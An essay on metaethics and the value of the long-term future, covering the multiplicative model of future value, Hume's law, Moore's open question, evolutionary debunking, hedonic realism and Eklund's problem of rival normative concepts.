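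One of those futures is their "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, nature is flourishing and there is hardly any suffering. If more happy lives make the world better, this future might still fall far short of the best feasible one because its population is too small. More generally, any choice a rich and peaceful society makes could be a mistake on some reasonable view. It might own digital minds that deserve rights, or create beings in constant bliss when achievement and friendship also matter. It might settle other star systems that should have remained wild, or leave them empty when they could have held flourishing lives.

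To model this, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.021. If there are five independent factors and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

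The model's result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, the typical future would score 0.5 and a single failure would matter much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of someone whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the median person's than to the luckiest person's. Multiplication is plausible for some goods, but it is much less clear that a future without great art, for example, would lose almost all its value.

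They also give an argument that doesn't rely on the product model. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a civilisation confined to one galaxy achieves at most one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used every galaxy would probably have to use them in a very specific way to achieve most of that value, since the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others.

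An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily mean that more outcomes come close to the best. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may be vast, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value still rises almost in proportion to resources. For more outcomes to come close, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for us to approach.

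It then matters how we combine good and bad. Suppose that x stars' worth of good things has a value of x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, and that x stars' worth of bad things has a value of −x/(1 + x). A utopia around one star is worth 0.5, just enough to be mostly great. Now suppose humanity fills 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and one of them contains only bad things. If we score the good and the bad separately, the good is worth just under 1 and the bad is worth −0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so the one bad star stops the future from being mostly great.

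If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the same future is worth almost 1. This makes a mostly great future easy to reach. Strangely, though, if a million galaxies of misery were balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, the future would be worth 0, and adding a utopia around one more star would make it mostly great.

The argument is a good reason to worry about choosing the wrong scoring rule, since the best outcome under one rule may be nearly worthless under another. But it doesn't support either realism or anti-realism, because only a narrow range of outcomes could count as good whether reality or human attitudes set the standard. The calculations also assume a complete ranking, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption".

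A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit, either. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them to fly. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one also need not be bleak. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

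### Choosing when nothing is best

An agent still has to act when there is no best option. If two unsurpassed options are incomparable, choosing either is reasonable, and the agent can decide by taste or by tossing a coin. To avoid ending up worse off after a series of swaps, the agent can remember every option it has given up and never accept anything worse than one of them. An agent who has swapped (9, 1) for (1, 8.9) would refuse (8.9, 1), because it is worse than (9, 1).

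Endless improvement is harder to deal with, because the rule "never choose an option when a better one is available" would forbid every option. In practice, a small loss from waiting often solves the problem. The trustees' fund does 1 − 1/n units of good if they spend it in year n, so waiting from year n to the next gains 1/(n(n + 1)) units. If each year of waiting also loses 0.001 units, the best year to spend the fund is year 32.

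If the gains don't shrink, a small drawback to continuing may not create a best outcome. Suppose a benefactor can write down any whole number, and that number of people will each get a happy day. Whatever she writes, a larger number would have been better. But she has a strong reason to write something, since nobody benefits if she keeps adding digits forever. She can decide in advance when to stop and, like Jove, accept any result that is good enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

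An agent whose options form a circle can at least refuse to keep trading, especially if each trade costs something.

An agent may also be unsure which ranking to use. Forethought considers three rankings, each of which gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The ranking without an upper limit on value gives common-sense utopia 0.0001, and the two with upper limits each give it 0.8. If the agent finds all three equally likely, the average is about 0.533, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia is slightly better than a 53% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise.

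But putting all three views on the same scale, from extinction to the best feasible future, was a choice. Forethought compares a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On that scale, the cautious option is far better, and the bold one is much worse than extinction. If we instead match the scales by finding where each pair of views seems to agree about how much is at stake, the bold option is much better than the cautious one.

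## Whether complete knowledge of the facts would show what is good

Suppose an agent with unlimited computation knew every physical fact, including what each patient would go through under every possible health policy, and drew every logical consequence. To get from those facts to what ought to happen, it would have to make a move that David Hume complained about in 1739. He said that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume thought the new word expressed a new relation, and he wanted an explanation of how it could follow from premises that lacked it.

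### Hume's law as a theorem

According to Hume's law, it can't follow, because purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to be. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, a New Zealander, attacked the law with examples that need only elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, boils them down to two arguments:

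- Tea is a common drink in England. Therefore, either tea is a common drink there or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Tea is not a common drink in England. Either it is a common drink there or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. If the either-or sentence is normative, the first argument goes from a fact about tea to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument goes from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion.

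In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell answers Prior by sorting sentences according to what could make them false. To apply her method to the universe of four switches, we pick some of the 16 worlds as ideal and count "the first switch ought to be on" as true if the first switch is on in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if it could go from true to false when we change which worlds are ideal and leave everything else alone, including which world is actual. "The first switch ought to be on" is normative because it is true if 1111 is the only ideal world and false if 0000 is. "The first switch is on" isn't normative, because it depends only on the actual world.

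The proof is short:

1. Take some true premises that no change of ideals can make false.
2. Suppose that some change of ideals would make the conclusion false.
3. After that change, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.
4. A valid argument never has true premises and a false conclusion, so this argument isn't valid.

Russell's version of the law makes an exception for arguments whose premises guarantee that changing the ideals can't make the conclusion false. Prior's first argument falls under this exception, because as long as tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal. His second argument doesn't need the exception, because its premises are already normative. They can both be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot.

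The exception also covers the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a doctor can't save both patients, it follows that she isn't obliged to, since there is no possible world, ideal or otherwise, where she saves both. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) objected to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell's later version allows for this too, because whatever is true in every possible world is true in every ideal one.

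None of this helps the ideal search rank anything. A normative conclusion that follows from the facts alone holds whichever worlds we pick as ideal, so it can't support one choice of ideals over another. The machine could derive that nobody ought to do the impossible, but not that 1111 is a better world than 0000.

The theorem does little to undermine moral realism, however. Russell proves similar results about other kinds of sentences, for example that premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future. Pigden points out that nobody infers from this that claims about the future lack a truth value. Pigden has also defended a more general barrier, on which premises that don't mention hedgehogs can't entail conclusions about hedgehogs, except trivially, and this is no reason to doubt that hedgehogs exist. These results also concern only logic, and a fact about value could depend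 on the physical facts without following from them logically.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's 1903 argument is about meaning as well as logic. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly as "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?". But someone who understands both words can seriously wonder whether a pleasant thing is good. Moore thought the same would happen with any natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

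But people once seriously wondered whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O, and it was. An open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still pick out the same thing. Chemists could discover what water is because people already used the word for the stuff in rivers and rain, and that stuff was there to analyse. Naturalists need something to play the same part for "good", and they have made several proposals:

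- For Richard Boyd, "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. He thinks this is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and cooperation.
- Frank Jackson starts from what people would believe about goodness, fairness and so on after arguing it all out. Moral words then refer to the descriptive properties that together fit those beliefs best.
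- Peter Railton holds that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to want it. An act is right if it is rational from a social point of view that gives everyone's interests equal weight.

The ideal search could make much use of any of these three methods. With Boyd's, it could trace the causes of every use of the word "good" in history. But the methods could lead to different properties, and a complete record of causes doesn't show which method to use. People made a similar choice in chemistry when they let chemical composition, rather than taste or appearance, decide what counts as water. If another community chose differently, we could accept that they use the word for something else.

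Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use moral words to guide and criticise conduct as we do, although a different property regulates their use. Suppose that killing one person to save five is right by our property and wrong by theirs. If a surgeon from each planet considered the same patient, and one said "we ought to" and the other "we ought not to", Boyd's theory implies that both would be right. This is hard to accept, because most people think that the surgeons disagree.

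Timothy Williamson replied to a similar case in his 2025 book *Good as Usual* by arguing that even if the two communities are talking past each other, both could be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts this but thinks it makes realism too easy to establish. The surgeons could agree about everything that is true on either planet and still have to decide what to do with the patient.

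### Moral axioms

The non-naturalists Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Michael Huemer think that we can know basic moral truths by reflection, much as we know mathematical truths. Huemer thinks that intuitions can justify moral beliefs. If needless suffering seems bad to us after careful thought, he argues, we are justified in believing that it is bad until we find a reason for doubt. Scanlon thinks that mathematics and morality are separate domains, each with its own standards of truth, and that neither needs support from science as long as it doesn't conflict with science.

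If they are right, a machine with unlimited computation has an advantage, since it could derive every theorem from a set of moral axioms and find hidden conflicts between the axioms, as Arrhenius did for four plausible principles about populations. But it needs axioms to begin with. The other standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor disprove the axiom of choice. A machine that drew every consequence would have one list of theorems that follow from adding the axiom and another that follow from adding its denial. It could make similar lists for "always save the greater number" and "never kill one person to save others", but the lists would not by themselves show which principle is correct.

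In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) argue that even in mathematics, intuitions do not support axioms the way observations support laws of nature, because scientists agree on the data their theories have to explain. In ethics, people who disagree about killing one person to save five often disagree about the data, since each side's intuition about the case is part of its evidence.

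Realists can fairly reply that every inquiry starts from unproved assumptions. But then, even with unlimited computation, moral conclusions would be only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, so we need some reason to think those assumptions are true.

### Rival moralities and rival geometries

Paul Benacerraf raised the same problem for mathematics in 1973. Numbers don't cause anything, so it's hard to explain why our beliefs about them should be right. In Hartry Field's version, we may assume that our mathematical beliefs are true and only have to explain why they match the facts so well.

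Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, describes an answer called pluralism, which treats all of mathematics like geometry. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclidean geometry allows exactly one parallel line through the point, while hyperbolic geometry allows infinitely many. Each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space. If the same goes for rival theories of sets, then mathematicians would have had true beliefs whichever consistent theory they had adopted. The match between their beliefs and the truth would need no further explanation, because there is so much mathematical truth that they could hardly have missed it. Once we say which geometry we mean, the only question left is which one to use.

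In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane asked what would happen if morality were like geometry, with many properties that resemble obligation, which we can call ought-1, ought-2 and so on. Suppose a surgeon learns that she ought-1 to kill one patient to save five, that she ought-2 not to, and that the English word "ought" refers to ought-1. She now has all the facts, including the normative ones, but she may still wonder whether to kill the patient. She can accept both ought-facts, just as a student can learn two geometries, but she can't both kill the patient and spare him. Matti Eklund thinks this is in effect a challenge he had already raised about rival normative concepts.

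Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument. He concludes that even if there are moral facts, knowing them wouldn't settle what to do, which is the main thing people want from them.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, discusses two objections from Sarah McGrath. One is that some facts do seem to settle a question of this kind. For example, knowing that it will rain seems to settle whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that it doesn't, since nothing about what you ought to expect follows logically from a fact about the weather. His reply is consistent, but it makes his argument less worrying for realists, because it means that all facts, not just moral ones, leave such questions open in this sense.

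McGrath also suggests that goodness may have no rival properties. Some philosophers say this about consciousness, since it is hard to imagine an unconscious creature having a property just like consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by goodness at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help. Someone who also checks whether helping would be good has, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many".

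The example shows that a decent person can act without thinking about goodness, but not that someone convinced that she ought, all things considered, to stay on the bank can sensibly treat the matter as open. A realist could say that coming to know what you ought to do is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane objects that if settling is a factual relation, there is also a rival relation, settling-2, between what we ought-2 to do and our decisions, and we would have to choose between them. The realist can reply that settling-2 only resembles settling and so doesn't settle what to do, just as something that only resembles stopping doesn't stop a car. Clarke-Doane would then ask why ignoring ought-1 is a worse failing than ignoring ought-2, and the realist would have to show that one of them is privileged.

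### Do moral facts explain anything?

We believe in protons because they explain what we observe. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts don't explain our observations in this way. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", part of the explanation for that thought is that a proton went by. If you turn a corner and see children setting fire to a cat, you will think "that's wrong". It seems we can explain that thought by the burning cat, your eyesight and your upbringing, without assuming that the act is wrong.

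Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 by asking what you would have thought if the act hadn't been wrong. For it not to have been wrong, something else would have had to be different. Perhaps the children would have been stroking the cat, and you wouldn't have thought they were doing wrong. So your belief does depend on the wrongness. We also explain events by people's characters, as when historians say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. If Harman objects that such explanations assume some moral theory, Sturgeon can answer that inferring a proton from a vapour trail also assumes some physics.

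The ideal search shows that each side is partly right. It could predict your outburst from the motion of particles without using the word "wrong", but it could also do so without using the word "cat", and cats exist. So a property can be real and can explain things even if a sufficiently detailed physics doesn't need to mention it. But the machine can find the cats among the particles only with a criterion for what counts as a cat, and Sturgeon's test likewise assumes that we already know which acts are wrong. Someone who thought cruelty to animals was fine could run the test and get a different result.

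Paul Horwich thinks that our ordinary mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than our moral ones, because physicists use mathematics to explain their observations. Clarke-Doane disagrees, and sees no good epistemological reason to be a realist about mathematics but not about morality.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In 2006 Sharon Street argued that realists also have trouble with the explanation that we do have for our values. People tend to think that they should care for their children and return favours, and ancestors with those tendencies would have left more descendants. Charles Darwin suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asks realists how this influence is related to the stance-independent truth about value, and gives them two options:

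- **There is no relation.** Evolution then pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it.
- **Evolution favoured ancestors who could detect the truth.** This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. Parents who looked after their children had more surviving descendants whether or not it was true that they should, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

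David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our values would match the moral truth, and he offers an explanation. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good and argues that, because evolution gave us values that promote survival, our values roughly match the truth, even though neither caused the other. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth in order to defend our knowledge of moral truths. But Field's version of Benacerraf's challenge allows this, and biologists similarly assume that the things we see are there when they explain why eyesight is reliable.

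A more serious problem is that Darwin's hive-bee people could give the same explanation. They would assume that killing brothers is good and point out that evolution led them to believe it. Both peoples could take reassurance from Enoch's account, though at most one of them is right about killing brothers. So the account may show that we can keep our moral beliefs, but it couldn't help a neutral searcher decide between our beliefs and theirs.

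Another reply is that evolution made us intelligent, and we then used that intelligence to work out moral truths, just as we used it to work out quantum mechanics, which was no use to our ancestors. Street answers that moral reasoning tests some of our values against others, and that the same evolutionary forces shaped all of them. Physicists, by contrast, can check their theories against experiments. A machine did not evolve, but if it took its moral axioms from human judgments, those axioms would reflect whatever influence evolution had on the judgments.

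Naturalists can choose Street's second option more easily. If goodness is a matter of meeting needs, it isn't surprising that our ancestors benefited from noticing it. But naturalists still have to explain why goodness is that property, and Street suspects their explanation would rely on the values whose origin is in question.

### Value that shows itself in experience

The machine may have the best chance of discovering what is good if some facts are already facts about value, and we learn them by having certain experiences. Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, argues that goodness and badness are felt qualities. In her view, all positive experiences share a quality that we can describe accurately only as goodness, and all negative experiences share the quality of badness. She developed this theory in *The feeling of value* (2016).

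Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, reaches a similar view by asking which of our ways of forming moral beliefs we can trust:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward to see what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable at producing moral beliefs.

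In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), Sinhababu supports the third premise by pointing to moral disagreement. When people disagree about fundamental moral questions, some of them must be wrong, and the disagreement is wide enough to cast doubt on most of the ways we form moral beliefs. He thinks introspection is an exception, because we learn from it that pleasure is good in the same way that we learn that sounds have volume. He would have us give up every other moral belief that doesn't follow from the goodness of pleasure, though by doubting those beliefs rather than rejecting them.

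If this is right, it answers several of the earlier arguments. It is consistent with Hume's law, because "this experience is good" is a normative premise. It meets Harman's demand, because the felt goodness of pleasure would help to explain why we believe that pleasure is good. It may also avoid Street's dilemma, if we can reliably notice what our own experiences are like, however evolution shaped our other values. The facts would also give the machine a way to rank worlds, by how much felt goodness and badness they contain. But the machine would have to know what it is like to be each creature, and it might not be able to learn that from a list of particle positions.

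Joe Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) criticises this kind of argument. If the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure, then direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't acquaint us with its value. Rawlette's theory avoids this objection, because on her view goodness just is the felt quality. But it then faces a version of Moore's question, because someone could examine pleasure as closely as they liked, agree that it feels good, and still wonder whether that gives anyone a reason to fill the universe with it. Similarly, we can know by introspection that a sound is loud without knowing whether there should be more loud sounds.

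### Minds built differently

A good test of the theory is what it implies about disagreements between very different minds. A species that loves sunlight and another that loves the dark are an easy case, because under the theory both kinds of enjoyment are good and the machine can count them both.

A mind that felt neither pleasure nor pain and wanted only to build staircases would never have had an experience that showed it anything was good. A hedonic realist can compare it to someone deaf from birth, whose failure to notice the volume of sounds is no evidence that sounds have no volume. That comparison seems fair, but the staircase-builder couldn't check our report that pleasure is good by introspection, and it could easily explain the report as a quirk of animals like us. Realists therefore shouldn't expect to convince it.

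The hardest case is a creature that feels exactly what we feel when we burn a hand, introspects, and sincerely reports that the feeling is good. If its introspection is mistaken, then introspection can be wrong about value, and we need a reason to trust ours over the creature's. Sinhababu defines reliability as the probability of being right, so if half of all possible minds were like this creature, introspection across all of them would be no more reliable than a coin toss.

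A realist might say instead that the creature can't be feeling pain, because nobody could feel pain and find it good. But perhaps that is only because a feeling doesn't count as pain unless the creature minds it. Street argued along these lines that the badness of pain depends on the attitude of the creature in pain. If so, the badness isn't stance-independent. To avoid this, the realist has to say that creatures mind pain because it is bad, and that any mind that feels pain and pays attention will recognise its badness. That may be true, but our introspection can't show it, because we can look into only one kind of mind.

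Sinhababu's second argument doesn't depend on counting minds. It starts from the premise that something is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver. He treats pleasure at something as accurate or inaccurate, much as a perception can be, and argues that pleasure is the only thing that every such perceiver would be accurate in being pleased by. If so, a creature that suffers at the sight of other people's happiness is reacting inaccurately, however many creatures share its reaction. But someone who denies that pleasure is good will also deny that this reaction is inaccurate, so the argument needs independent support for calling it inaccurate.

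Finally, some minds could have a kind of experience that is as different from pleasure as sound is from colour, and that seems just as plainly good to them. Sinhababu can allow for this, since he doubts that there are other goods but doesn't rule them out. But the machine would then have two goods to weigh, and a creature that had felt only one couldn't say how much of it was worth a given amount of the other. The machine could build a mind that felt both and ask it to compare them. However, it could build one that preferred the first good and another that preferred the second, and it would need a reason to believe one over the other.

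## What would make one set of values privileged

McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, imagines an oracle who tells moral realists that there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind, that people have excellent access to these facts, and that nearly all our moral beliefs are true because of them. Realists might still have reason to worry, because the oracle could tell another community the same thing about a different set of facts. The two communities could then act in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

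### "Ought" and "ought*"

The two surgeons on Earth and Moral Twin Earth were already close to this position. Horgan and Timmons invented the case to attack Boyd's theory of what moral words refer to, and a better theory might avoid their objection. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund used similar cases to raise a problem less about words than about which values to live by.

Eklund starts from what he calls a concept's normative role, roughly the part it plays in guiding action. People who judge that they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, and they tend to blame those who don't. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund calls the members of an imagined community "the Others". Their word has the same normative role as our "ought" but applies to different actions. We can write their concept as "ought*".

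Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two treatments. Treatment A would give each of ten people with mild asthma 3 more units of welfare, or 30 in total. Treatment B would give the sickest patient 8 more units. If our "ought" refers to producing the most welfare, and "ought*" refers to doing the most for whoever is worst off, then the hospital ought to buy A and ought* to buy B. Both statements are true, but the hospital can act on only one of them.

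The two concepts could also differ much more. Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, mentions the possibility that "right" refers to maximising utility and "right*" to maximising disutility.

We can say truly that there is more reason to do what we ought to do, and the Others can say just as truly that there is more reason* to do what they ought* to do. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry". The symmetry is alarming only for concepts that are supposed to have real authority over what we do. As McPherson points out, someone playing chess could be playing crazyhouse, a variant with different legal moves, but that is no reason to feel anxious about the game.

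In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) gives two reasons to think that the Others are possible. First, leading theories of reference rely on more than a word's role. Boyd's theory relies on what causes people to use the word, and Jackson's on what they believe about it, and both could differ between communities whose words played the same role. Second, it is hard to see how a role in motivating people could determine which property a word refers to.

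### Ardent realism

The Others are compatible with what Eklund calls mere realism, the view that some normative statements are true independently of anyone's mind. There would be facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do, as in Clarke-Doane's pluralism. Ardent realism is the stronger view that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting. Anyone who hopes the ideal search will find privileged values is hoping that ardent realism is true.

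But what would it mean for reality to favour our concepts over the Others'? Eklund thinks that any answer faces a dilemma:

- **Normative terms.** We could say that the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use. But the Others can reply that the privileged* concepts are the ones they ought* to use, and we are back where we started.
- **Descriptive terms.** We could say that the privileged concepts are the ones with some neutral feature, such as being easy to learn. Both communities could then check which concepts have it. But we wanted to know which concepts should guide our actions, and we seem to have changed the subject. Someone else could also propose a different feature.

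An ardent realist could insist that reality favours some concepts in a way nobody can put into words. Eklund calls this "rather desperate", because if nobody can express how reality favours them, presumably nobody can think it either.

In a review of the book, McPherson complains that ardent realism is stated only as a metaphor and that Eklund doesn't identify any philosopher who holds it. Some theists could take the metaphor literally. If God is the most fundamental part of reality, and God prefers some actions to others, then reality does favour those actions. Other ardent realists have to explain "favours" differently, or show that we never have to choose between rival concepts.

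### Ruling out the Others

Eklund treats the second of these strategies as the ardent realist's best hope, although he doesn't claim that it works. The strategy is modeled on the word "and". We can infer both P and Q from "P and Q", and we can infer "P and Q" from P together with Q. These rules arguably allow "and" only one meaning. If the role of "ought" fixed its reference in the same way, "ought*" would have to apply to the same actions as "ought". The hospital case would then be impossible as described, and anyone who disagreed with us about which treatment to buy would be disagreeing about a single fact.

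Laura and François Schroeter argued in 2021 that normative role doesn't fix reference on any plausible description of that role, and Lau finds this convincing. The comparison with "and" looks weak. We can use the rules for "and" to work out when a sentence containing it follows from other sentences, but we can't work out whether "ought" applies to buying A or buying B from the fact that people feel motivated and blame one another.

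Even if roles did fix reference, the Others could have a concept with a slightly different role. They might, for example, blame wrongdoers by pitying them instead of resenting them. Eklund calls this the embarrassment of riches, because too many roles would each fix a reference. Each community would then have its own system of concepts, and we would still want to know which system to live by.

Roles might also fix reference for an irrelevant reason. In one of Eklund's examples, a god decides on a whim that every concept with the role of "right" will refer to a certain property. There could then be no rival to "right", but this would be no reason to let that property guide our actions. Similarly, if a song has been sung only once, that performance is the best so far but may still be bad.

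McPherson thinks that fixing a word's reference has nothing to do with what ardent realists want. He imagines a word that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. No other word could share its rules and differ in meaning, but reality surely doesn't favour using it. He also points out that T. M. Scanlon has denied that there could be rivals to our normative concepts but hasn't accepted that reality favours ours.

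Eklund answers that he meant only that ardent realism requires ruling out rivals, not that ruling them out is enough. If there are no rivals, we can't raise the problem of choosing between them. But he admits that cases like the capricious god may bring the problem back, and says that if they do, "so much the worse for ardent realism".

### Elite properties

Some metaphysicians think a few properties are elite, meaning they mark real divisions in nature. Negative electric charge is a good candidate, unlike the property of being either a teapot or north of Lisbon. Perhaps "ought" is privileged because it picks out an elite property and "ought*" doesn't. The philosopher Kris McDaniel says something like this would be enough for him.

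Eklund replies with an example that Clarke-Doane also uses. Two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods. One of them happens to like whatever contains a certain chemical element, so its word picks out the more elite property, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste.

An elite property also might not match our values. Eklund calls it speculation that few normative concepts pick out such properties, and further speculation that ours do. Lau notes that even Billy Dunaway, who defends the use of eliteness in ethics, grants that several candidates may be about equally elite. Someone who relies on eliteness can test their view by imagining they learned that doing the most for the worst off is the elite property. If they would still buy treatment A, eliteness isn't what they care about.

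### Dasgupta on preferred standards

Shamik Dasgupta argues that even science can't get a preferred standard from elite properties, which he calls "natural". His argument uses the word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Most of us think that sorting emeralds by whether they are green helps us understand them better than sorting them by whether they are grue. A realist says this is because green is more natural.

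Sider (2022) summarises the challenge in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. Properties are abundant, so besides the natural ones there are "shmatural" ones, which stand to the natural ones as grue stands to green. "Shmvalue" belongs to theories stated in shmatural terms, just as value is supposed to belong to theories stated in natural terms. Dasgupta thinks realists can't explain why we should aim for value and not shmvalue.

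Sider replies that, if we understand objectivity properly, rival concepts do not make the facts stated in ours any less objective. An ethical realist could say the same about "ought" and "ought*", but this seems to protect only mere realism, because both sets of facts would be objective and the hospital would still have to choose a treatment.

The comparison does give ethical realists some help, because if the argument works equally well against preferring green to grue, many people will suspect that something is wrong with it. But scientists have a test that doesn't depend on valuing natural properties. Someone who has seen only grue emeralds and expects the next ones to be grue will predict that emeralds first examined after the date are blue, and will be wrong. The Others won't make a similar mistake, because all their beliefs about what they ought* to do are already true.

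Dasgupta has also argued against non-naturalists, who think that goodness is a property unlike any that science studies. According to the summary in *A critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism*, he asks why anyone should promote this special property, claims there is no answer, and concludes that the property can't be goodness. A non-naturalist may reply that the property is goodness, and that nobody needs a further reason to promote what is good. That is a fair answer to someone who already agrees which property is goodness. But the Others could say the same about a special property of their own, and Dasgupta's question would then be how being unlike any other gives a property its authority.

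### Authority as a basic fact

Perhaps we shouldn't expect to explain this authority in other terms. Stephanie Leary suggests that some properties may have a basic feature of being normative. Eklund replies that the word for this feature must be either normative or descriptive, so the original dilemma returns. The Others can have their own word, "normative*", for a feature of their own.

McPherson thinks this misunderstands what authority is. A chess player may have to make a certain move to win, while etiquette forbids it because it would embarrass the opponent. These standards can conflict because neither claims to have the final say. But he thinks it makes no sense to imagine two standards that each have final authority over what to do and give opposite instructions. He therefore proposes that ardent realism is true under three conditions:

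1. Some ways of valuing and acting have authoritative properties that count in their favour.
2. No competing ways have such properties.
3. The favoured ways have no authoritative properties that count against them.

McPherson thinks that someone who takes such a property as basic, if asked why having it matters, should answer that mattering consists in having it. An all-knowing being could tell which properties had authority. If it found none, then no properties would be authoritative. Realists already had to answer this familiar form of nihilism, so McPherson thinks the Others add nothing to it.

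McPherson is right that imagining the Others doesn't prove there is no such thing as authority. But his conditions don't specify what authority is, and he allows that we might not be able to understand its nature. If a hospital learned only that one of several treatments was authoritatively favoured, it still wouldn't know which one to buy.

### Lau's second dilemma

Lau thinks the ardent realist's best option is to find a real definition of "privileged", one that says what the property is and not just what the word means. For example, to be water is to be H<sub>2</sub>O. This definition isn't circular, and it is still about water. A similar definition of "privileged" would avoid both problems in Eklund's dilemma.

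Chemists could test the definition of water because they could already identify water and break it down with an electric current. We have no such independent grasp of what it means for a concept to be privileged. Any sign of privilege will either be normative, such as our having reason to use the concept, or it will be unclear why it matters. Philosophers define some normative notions in terms of others, as when they explain knowledge partly in terms of justification. We can't define privilege this way, because it is supposed to vindicate the normative concepts that the definition would take for granted.

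Lau thinks that even if everybody accepted a definition on which "ought" is privileged and "ought*" isn't, we would still have to explain why this settles which concept to use. The ardent realist has two ways to explain it, and Lau finds both unattractive.

One answer is that facts settle what to do by showing us how to achieve our ends. The fact that there is ice cream in the fridge settles what to do for someone who craves it. But then privilege would matter only to people who wanted to use privileged concepts, and few people choose their concepts that way. Even if they did, this would not satisfy ardent realists, who think we should care about privilege because it matters independently of whether we care. They could define privilege as whatever serves our ends, but it would then depend on us.

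The other way is to say that action has a built-in aim, as belief may aim at truth, and that privileged concepts serve this aim. Lau lists six competing proposals for what the aim is, including understanding oneself, meeting challenges and making oneself into a unified agent. It isn't obvious how using privileged concepts would serve any of these. David Enoch has also objected that someone could ask why they should perform actions rather than "schmactions", which have a different aim.

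### What expressivists can offer

Expressivists think that "ought" expresses an attitude, so they don't need a special property for it to refer to. Eklund considers whether expressivism could still give ardent realists the objectivity they want. R. M. Hare, who held a similar view, thought that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply universally and override other considerations. He tried to derive a form of utilitarianism from these features alone. If he had succeeded, everyone who made moral judgements would have been committed to the result. But we could still ask why we should make moral judgements instead of moral* ones, which have slightly different features.

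Another idea relies on the view that calling a statement true just repeats it. If "we ought to buy A" and "we ought* to buy A" both express approval of buying A, then someone who approves of it will call both true. The conflict disappears, but only because one person is using both words to express the same approval, which doesn't show that reality favours buying A.

Camil Golub argued in 2022 that if our concepts really compete with the Others', we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make this so. If the answer is how the world is, realists who aren't expressivists can say the same. If the answer is the role that "ought" plays, we face all the problems about roles again.

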